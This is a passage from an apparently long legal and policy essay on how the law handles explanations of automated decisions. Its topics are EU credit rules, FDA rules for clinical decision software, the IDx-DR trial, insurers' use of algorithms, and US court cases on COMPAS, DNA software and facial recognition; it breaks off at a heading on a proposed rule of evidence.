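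Researchers disagree about whether statements of this kind explain a decision well enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend them, but Zhong and colleagues argue that EU and US law require completely faithful explanations, which reveal the reasoning the model actually used, and that explanations produced afterwards do not reveal it. On their view, a lender would have to use an interpretable model for these decisions.

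The 2025 judgment fits the first view better, since the Court expressly allowed for counterfactual statements and never required companies to use interpretable models. A true counterfactual also describes how the model that made the decision behaves. But paragraph 62 only permits a national court to find such a statement sufficient, and the court need not accept whatever a company sends. A single, selective statement could leave the applicant unable to contest the most questionable part of the decision. A lender would have a stronger legal position if it reported several changes that would have altered the result, including any that look hard to justify, along with the data it used and the reason the applicant's case went to the opaque model.

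### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, consumers have also had a newer right under Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, they should be able to obtain human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves automated processing". This means they can give the lender their point of view, request a review of the assessment and the decision, and ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

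| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The lender |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including its logic and risks |
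| Human review | If the company relies on a contract or on consent | Whenever the assessment involves automated processing |

The difference between "involves" and "solely" matters greatly to hybrid lenders. In the example of the 1,000 low scores, the lender's staff investigated the 500 applicants with opaque scores, so Article 22 might not cover those decisions. The directive would still give these applicants a right to an explanation, because an automated score was part of the assessment.

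The duty also falls on the lender even if an agency produced the score. A lender that buys an opaque score may be unable to explain it, a problem that worried the Court in SCHUFA. To comply, the lender will probably need a contract requiring the agency to supply usable explanations, or to rerun its model on altered data when an applicant asks.

For a residual decision, the review may help the applicant more than the explanation does, provided the employee reassesses the applicant's income and debts instead of deferring to the score.

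The directive also bars a lender from cancelling a loan or worsening its terms because the opaque model wrongly approved the borrower, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. But it covers only consumer credit, which makes it narrower than the GDPR. It would probably not have helped the Austrian customer, who wanted an ordinary phone contract.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which can differ. Muller, in a presentation on Germany's draft bill, noted that it included the duties on assessing creditworthiness but did not specify the obligation to explain credit decisions. This matters because an applicant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender. National courts must interpret their own law in line with the directive as far as they can, and could use the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as a guide to what a clear explanation contains.

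### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the new article would permit automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with limited exceptions. It would also loosen the exception for contracts by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary even if an employee could have made it.

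That would remove one of the strongest objections to automated credit refusals, since a bank employee can nearly always assess a loan application. It would matter less for explanations, because lenders would still have to explain automated refusals under Article 15 and the Consumer Credit Directive.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, seemed to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, which it expects to do in February. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until a final text adopted by both institutions takes effect.

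## Medical software: advice doctors can check, and devices that must prove they work

American law gives refused borrowers a right to reasons, but its rules on medical software give patients no such right. Instead, the rules encourage developers to let doctors check the software's advice, because software that allows this can avoid regulation as a medical device. Developers can choose not to explain the advice, but if doctors can't check it, the software is a device, and the developer may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective before selling it.

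### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it now forms section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The agency explains its reading of the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers or the agency. Software must meet all four conditions:

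| Condition | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns or signals from sensor systems | A program that looks for irregular rhythms in a heart tracing |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | A program that suggests a diagnosis using information from sources nobody can verify |
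| Support for a professional | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | A stroke alarm that demands an immediate response |

Only the last condition concerns explanation, so an interpretable model can still be a device. A short, readable rule that detects sepsis from a patient's record and sounds an alarm would be a device because the doctor has no time to review it. A small decision tree that measures a tumour on a scan would be a device because it analyses an image.

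### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It treated software as a device if the software gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. The agency reasoned that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias, and that a single answer makes this more likely.

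The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The four statutory conditions stayed the same.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
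| Risk score for a disease | A device | The same policy, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decisions | Failed both the professional-support and review conditions | Count only under the review condition |
| Medical information | What professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients | Can include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |
| What to tell the doctor | A plain-language account of the inputs, method, data and validation | Much the same, with more emphasis on usability and on avoiding information overload |

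One of the new examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it would be a device, because the doctor would have too little time to consider the basis for the prediction. An official said at a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a 24-hour prediction does not necessarily make software a device.

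Two law firms noted that the revision leaves much to the FDA's judgment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can later withdraw a non-enforcement policy, and they warn that risk scores could harm patients if developers have not validated them properly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Both observe that the guidance does not discuss AI specifically, although the FDA's commissioner had presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. In September 2026 the FDA still listed the January guidance as final.

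### What the doctor must be able to check

Two of the guidance's examples describe programs that differ mainly in what they disclose. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with the same diagnosis and similar demographics. It gives the doctor the full study reports, notes how strong each study is, and identifies the ones that best match the patient, so it meets the review condition. The other ranks depression treatments in a similar way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

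An opaque model can't point to a matching study in this way, but FDA officials have not ruled out such models. In a 2022 webinar, one official said that even deep neural networks could qualify for the exemption. The official added that the basis for a machine learning model's result could include how developers trained it and on which populations. In March 2026, FDA similarly said that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. The agency therefore doesn't require that the doctor can trace the model's calculation.

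General information about the model may not be enough, however. In another of FDA's examples, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. The developer describes the software's purpose, users and overall performance. The software still fails because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record or which key variables influenced its recommendations. They also lack details of the training and validation data, such as breast density and ethnicity, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

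The missing variables are the hardest of these to supply for an opaque model. A developer would probably turn to a post hoc method such as SHAP, despite its unstable rankings. The guidance doesn't address whether the listed variables must be the ones that drove the recommendation. The statute suggests they must, since a doctor who checks an inaccurate list has not reviewed the recommendation's basis. This is an inference, though, and none of the agency's examples settles the question.

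### Software that can show its basis most of the time

Suppose a program recommends follow-up care for 1,000 patients. For 800 of them, it applies a published guideline and shows the doctor which criterion the patient met. An opaque model makes the other 200 recommendations, and the doctor gets only a general description of how the model works. The guidance does not discuss such a program, so what follows is inference from the statute and the agency's examples.

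The exemption applies to a whole software function, not to individual recommendations. The FDA could not sensibly treat the same function as a device for one patient and as unregulated for the next. Under the statute, a function qualifies only if doctors are not meant to rely primarily on "any of such recommendations". If 800 of a function's 1,000 recommendations come with a full explanation but a doctor can only accept or ignore the other 200, the whole function would be a device on the most natural reading.

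The developer could argue that the condition depends on what the software is intended to do, and that a few failures don't change its purpose. The FDA expects some imperfection, since it recommends telling doctors when data are missing or corrupted. But the developer's argument would be stronger for a program that occasionally can't read a laboratory result than for a hybrid model, because the hybrid model's developer decided in advance to have an opaque model handle certain patients.

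The developer's better argument may be that the 200 recommendations also meet the condition. If the FDA accepted a description of the training data, validation results and key variables as the basis for those recommendations, all 1,000 would pass. The guidance sets no minimum coverage, so the outcome depends on how much information counts as a basis. Raising coverage from 80 to 95 per cent would not by itself change the outcome.

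### Splitting the product in two

A developer might try to keep the exemption for the readable part by treating the two parts as separate functions. Section 520(o)(2) bars the FDA from regulating an exempt function as a device merely because the same product contains a device function. When the FDA reviews the device function, it may still assess how the exempt function affects the device function.

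It is difficult to show that a hybrid product has two functions. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", which can be all or part of its intended use. A product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. Rules and an opaque model that both recommend follow-up care after a mammogram seem to share one purpose, so dividing them by technique would probably fail. Dividing them by medical purpose looks more promising. For example, the rules could recommend routine screening intervals, and the opaque model could recommend treatment for women with a previous cancer. These are inferences, because the guidance contains no rule for hybrid models.

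Even a successful split would leave the opaque part as a device, and the FDA could also examine the gate.

A simpler solution is for the software to make no recommendation in those 200 cases and tell the doctor so. It would then show its basis for every recommendation it made, and the patients in those cases would get an ordinary clinical decision. But a busy doctor might take the lack of a recommendation as reassurance. The FDA also counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias.

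### The device route and IDx-DR

The FDA sets stricter requirements for riskier devices. Some low-risk devices need no review before sale. Many others go through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. None of these routes requires the developer to use an interpretable model.

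In 2018 the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), through the De Novo route. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so IDx-DR could not have used it, however explainable its results were.

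Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff there used IDx-DR, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. Of the 852 people whose images the centre could grade, IDx-DR gave a result for 819, or 96.1 per cent.

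| | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR referred the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR advised a later retest | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test finds, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{173}{173+25}\approx 87.4\%,\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{556}{556+65}\approx 89.5\%.$$

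The FDA's announcement used these figures, while the published article gives 87.2 per cent for sensitivity and 90.7 per cent for specificity. Both sets exceed the targets the researchers fixed beforehand, which were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

A patient usually wants to know how likely her result is to be right. In the trial, 173 of the 238 people IDx-DR referred (73 per cent) had the disease. That share depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 10 per cent of 1,000 patients had it, the same error rates would produce about 87 correct referrals and 94 false alarms, so fewer than half of the referrals would be correct. Of the people the system cleared in the trial, 25, or about 4 per cent, had the disease, but that rate does not identify which people they were. An explanation might have helped a specialist find some of them, but only if someone had looked at cases the system had already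 cleared.

The system is partly explainable by design because it uses separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for and then combines their outputs. The FDA's decision still depended on the trial, which measured the whole system against an independent standard.

### How much authorised devices disclose

IDx-DR's trial was reported in unusual detail. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023. Of these summaries, 46.7 per cent did not report a study design, 53.3 per cent did not report the training sample size, and 95.5 per cent omitted demographic information. Only 24 per cent reported sensitivity.

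*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale that covered their data, models and performance. The average was 3.3. Scores were only 0.88 points higher for summaries published after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts issued joint principles for machine learning devices in 2021.

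The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, so these figures don't show that it cleared untested devices. But outsiders often can't check the evidence used to bring an opaque device to market. A doctor may therefore learn more about the data behind an exempt program, whose developer must disclose that data to keep the exemption, than about the data behind a device the FDA has cleared.

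### Whether testing can replace explanation

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. On this view, patients benefit more from a system that researchers have shown to be accurate than from a less accurate one whose reasoning doctors can follow.

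*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly recommends thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions, because existing explanations are weak. One example is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A map may highlight one area of a lung X-ray without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for.

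*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard counterexample. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One readable model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma. If an opaque model had learned the same pattern, testing it on more of those records would not have revealed the mistake, as in the bank's payment-holiday example.

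A trial can catch such errors if it tests what happens when doctors act on the software's advice. The aspirin comparison therefore supports opaque software only when the testing resembles a drug trial, and Lin and colleagues found reports of randomised trials for only six of the devices they examined. IDx-DR also answered a narrower question than most treatment software does, since experts could establish whether each patient had the disease. When a program recommends one of several treatments, nobody observes how the patient would have done on the others. An explanation is more useful in that case, because the doctor can at least check whether the program's reasons make medical sense.

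### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The FDA's review condition assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others, for instance to over-diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The models' explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays.

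| AI advice | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps, which could have warned clinicians about the biased models, recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

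Explanations can also make doctors trust AI more. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's own image, and global ones compared it with typical examples from the training data. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6 per cent of the time with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones. Local explanations also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right.

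Both experiments used images and invented clinical situations, and neither tested the kind of basis in the FDA's chemotherapy example. A doctor may find it easier to spot a guideline that doesn't fit the patient than a misleading patch of colour on an X-ray. Still, the results weaken the case for treating an available explanation as a safeguard in itself. The FDA acknowledges that developers may need usability testing to find out whether doctors can review a recommendation, but its officials had no specific advice on what such testing should involve.

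### The British regulator's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been studying the same problem together with developers through its AI Airlock. This is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out rules on real products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four companies and included a workshop on explainability.

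MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* defines explainability as the ability to state how and why a system reaches an output. The agency's explainability workshop considered what the term means to different people and how far explanations should go. The main result was a set of recommendations, published in the *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, for updating official policy so that AI devices have "the right level of transparency and explainability". That wording treats explanation as a matter of degree, much as bank supervisors do. The report connects the right level with trust among clinicians, patients and developers, and with preventing harm.

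The recommendations listed in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) are proposals rather than duties, and the MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance. A further phase of the programme ran until March 2026 and is described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. In the European Union, many AI medical devices will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

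### Refusals of insurance cover

Patients have a right to know why an American health insurer has refused to pay for their treatment. The insurer's software directly affects access to care in these cases, and the insurer's duty to give reasons resembles the one lenders owe to applicants they refuse.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the federal government pays for to cover older and disabled people. Since January 2024, a 2023 rule has required these insurers to decide whether treatment is medically necessary based on the patient's individual circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses coverage on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The insurer must then give the patient specific written reasons in language she can understand.

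The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied these duties to algorithms in a February 2024 memo to insurers. Insurers may use software to help with a decision, but not software that decides from a large dataset instead of the patient's own situation. For example, if a program predicts from similar patients that someone will need 17 days in a nursing facility, the insurer can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. In November 2024 CMS proposed further rules on AI and discrimination but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025, so the general duties apply to AI as they do to any other method.

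California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, goes further by prohibiting AI software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make that decision. Software that helps with it must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. California law separately requires insurers to explain refusals clearly, including the criteria they used and the clinical reasons. SB 1120 covers state-regulated insurers. It does not cover most plans that employers fund themselves, or Medicare Advantage plans, for which federal law displaces most state regulation.

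Suppose a California insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment. Readable rules approve 800, and an opaque model recommends refusing the other 200. However accurate the model is, a clinician must decide each of those 200 requests, and the patient must get that clinician's reasons for any refusal. In effect, the law requires the approve-only design that a lender could choose, so the model is never the only explanation for a refusal.

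Whether the clinician's reasons are the real ones depends on how carefully she reviews the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica before either rule took effect, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after software had flagged it. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. SB 1120 gives regulators a way to look for such hasty reviews, because insurers must keep their software open to inspection and periodically review its use and results. An inspector could compare the model's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions. If the clinicians had agreed with all 200 refusals within seconds, their written reasons would probably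 not be the real ones.

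## Risk scores and forensic software in American criminal courts

Some American courts let a judge consider an unexplained risk score at sentencing if the judge's own reasons support the sentence without it. This resembles California's rule for health insurers, which can't refuse to cover treatment based on software alone because a clinician has to make the decision and give reasons for it. Courts disagree more about forensic software, which helps to show who committed a crime. Some have ordered prosecutors to let the defence inspect the program's code, while others have found this unnecessary.

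### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. Northpointe, a private company, had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments choose supervision and treatment for offenders. On a scale of one to ten, the assessment rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

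The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS violated his constitutional right to due process because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, they described a group and not him, and they took his sex into account.

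| What Loomis could see | What Loomis could not see |
|---|---|
| His three scores | How the software calculated them |
| 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as 12 earlier arrests | How much each answer counted |
| A published guide, which described the scores as based largely on criminal history | How the software used his sex |

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim without a dissent. The court reasoned that he could correct any wrong answers and use other facts to argue that the scores were inaccurate. The judge also had the same copy of the assessment as Loomis, so the sentence didn't rest on evidence withheld only from him. But while a defendant in his position can point out that he has 10 arrests rather than 12, he can't argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

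Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Because of the secrecy, the court never found out who was right. It held that the use of sex was acceptable either way because it made the predictions more accurate.

The court agreed with the objection that COMPAS predicts how groups of people with similar histories behave and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual. It therefore limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

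Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals
- some studies question whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the scores against a Wisconsin population, and such tools need regular adjustment as populations change
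- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing

These warnings give a judge general reasons to doubt the scores, but no way to tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

Loomis was therefore entitled to the judge's reasons for the sentence, but not to an account of how COMPAS had produced his scores. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote that a judge may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. Loomis's judge had cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, but said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". The difference between considering a score and relying on it is hard to enforce in practice, because a judge who has seen three high scores can't easily know what the sentence would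 have been without them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson also agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about it, but the court refused.

### A secret formula that may have been simple

Loomis could not see how his scores were calculated because the formula was a trade secret, not because it was too complex. A court could have ordered its disclosure to his lawyers and experts, who could then have examined it in confidence and worked out which answers had raised his scores.

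Several comparisons suggest that the formula was not much more accurate than very simple ones. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model with four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made the best-known comparison in 2018, using records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years in about 65 per cent of cases, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right in about 67 per cent. Groups of people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant and decided by majority vote, were about as accurate as the simple formula.

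Rudin and her colleagues derived a short list of rules from the same county's records. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. Their accuracy was also about two-thirds. Ferry and colleagues' hybrid, which added a random forest, did only slightly better on these data.

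Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk scale used only six inputs, not the 137 they had mentioned. If so, the case for disclosure is stronger, because a defence expert could probably explain a six-input formula to a judge. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues disputed a different part of the work in 2020. They reproduced the result for human predictions under the original conditions, but found that statistical models did better than people when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right, or when people and models were both given more detailed information. Their finding favours statistical models over unaided judgment, but it does not justify keeping the models secret.

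Official evaluations of COMPAS gave figures in the same range. A New York study reported 71 per cent accuracy. A California study measured the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. On this measure, COMPAS reached the conventional standard of 0.70 for reoffending in general but not for violent reoffending.

Courts that accepted a secret score apparently did not get better predictions than a short list of rules would have given them. Such a list is still not good enough to base a sentence on, because the models compared in Florida were all wrong about a third of the time, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime.

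### DNA software and the source code

In 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby. Some of the DNA samples from the guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on a revolver and the mask.

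Programs of this kind report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data would be under two explanations:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the defendant contributed})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}.$$

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be a thousand times more probable if the defendant had contributed. To calculate it, the program needs assumptions about how often the test goes wrong. Suppose one person left DNA on a gun, and the test finds only variant A at a point where the defendant has variants A and B. Either the test missed B, which analysts call drop-out, or the DNA is someone else's. If $d$ is the chance of missing any one copy, and a tenth of the copies in the population are A, the ratio for this point is

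$$LR=\frac{d(1-d)}{0.01(1-d^2)+0.18\,d(1-d)}.$$

The 0.01 is the share of people with two copies of A, and the 0.18 is the share with one.

| Assumed drop-out rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 4.5 |

The result slightly favours the defendant under the first assumption but counts against him under the others. Real programs use much more complex models and combine the evidence from many points, so a programmer's choices can have a large effect on the final figure.

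Pickett's lawyers asked to see TrueAllele's source code. Mark Perlin, who co-founded its developer, Cybergenetics, and testified for the prosecution, answered that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The defence expert objected that he needed to run the program as well as read the code. The trial judge refused the defence request.

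New Jersey's Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reversed that decision and ordered access to the code under a protective order, which lets the defence examine a trade secret without revealing it to competitors. A defendant must first show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific the request is, whether the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant factors.

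Prosecutors had argued that tests of the program made access to its code unnecessary. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had carried out 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six. The court wanted an evaluation by someone without a stake in the product. It also distinguished between whether the statistical method is sound and whether the code carries it out correctly, two questions that the studies had combined. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused similar requests, but the New Jersey judges thought many of them had relied on an early Pennsylvania ruling without further scrutiny, building a "house of cards".

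The best evidence for inspecting code came from a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. An outside review found that it left some of the DNA data out of its calculations without alerting the user, and the city stopped using it. The evidence from STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is weaker. The court cited coding errors in STRmix that had affected 60 cases, but acknowledged that testing, not reading the code, had first revealed errors in the program. STRmix (2021) later disputed some of the claims about its product in the case's briefs.

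TrueAllele was secret, and it was also so complicated that even all 170,000 lines of its source code would not have given Pickett an explanation in the ordinary sense. With the code, his expert could have run the program, changed its assumptions and looked for mistakes. Pickett would have learned less from this than a defendant could from a disclosed COMPAS formula, but much more than from a likelihood ratio alone.

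The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled the other way on the same program. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), it upheld the use of TrueAllele's results, which the trial judge had allowed after finding at a hearing that scientists generally accepted the program's method. It also found no error in the refusal to give the defence the source code. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2022), Wakefield was not entitled to the code for that hearing or for confronting the witnesses against him at trial. A concurring opinion suggested a protective order for future cases, so a better-framed request might still succeed in New York.

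The main difference between the two courts was that New York's required only that the method be accepted before admitting the result, while New Jersey's also wanted the defence to be able to check the program that applied it. New York's standard still places some limits on such evidence. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) contrasts the New York ruling with the court's 2020 decision in People v. Williams, where a slim majority found that a trial judge should not have admitted a program's output without a full hearing.

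### Facial recognition and the unused evidence

Prosecutors offered TrueAllele's results as evidence of guilt, but police often use facial recognition earlier in a case, to find a suspect, and the jury may never hear about it. In 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. The state's analysts found no match for an image from the security camera, so detectives sent the footage to the New York City police, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked his photograph from a set of six.

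Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the program's name, source code and error rates, the picture that the analyst had submitted, any edits to it and the full list of candidates. Prosecutors supplied two of the items and argued that the case rested on the two witnesses. The Appellate Division disagreed in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) and ordered disclosure of the rest. The court noted that if the software had matched the wrong man, the witnesses would have chosen from photographs that did not include the robber. The other candidates on the list might have led the defence to the real culprit. But the court refused to exclude the two identifications, which the defence could challenge at trial.

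The disclosure order did Arteaga little good. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024), prosecutors responded that they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children.

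The state's highest court narrowed the ruling on 24 June 2026. Tybear Miles faced a murder charge after police searched for his face using an Instagram photograph. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and in another, pictures of him filled the first five of ten places. A trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case.

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected that "rigid thirteen-item checklist". Prosecutors must identify the tools they used, including the software's version, available error rates and operator. They must also disclose how they used them, including the original photograph, any edited copies and the matches. The court expected this to be the minimum disclosure in most cases. Source code and other trade secrets stay protected until the defendant shows a particularized need for them,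 which Miles had not yet done. His lawyer told the justices he did not know how helpful the code would be.

The division makes sense for facial recognition. Developers train these programs on thousands of images, and the programs adjust themselves to whichever features best predict a match, so the code alone may not reveal why the program placed one man eighth and another first. A jury can more easily use the list of candidates, the quality of the photograph and the error rate on similar photographs. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, pointed out that such systems find similarities, not matches, and that police may set the threshold low so that the list is always full. A defendant who knows that can ask whether the program would have returned ten names even if the culprit had not been in the database.

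### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

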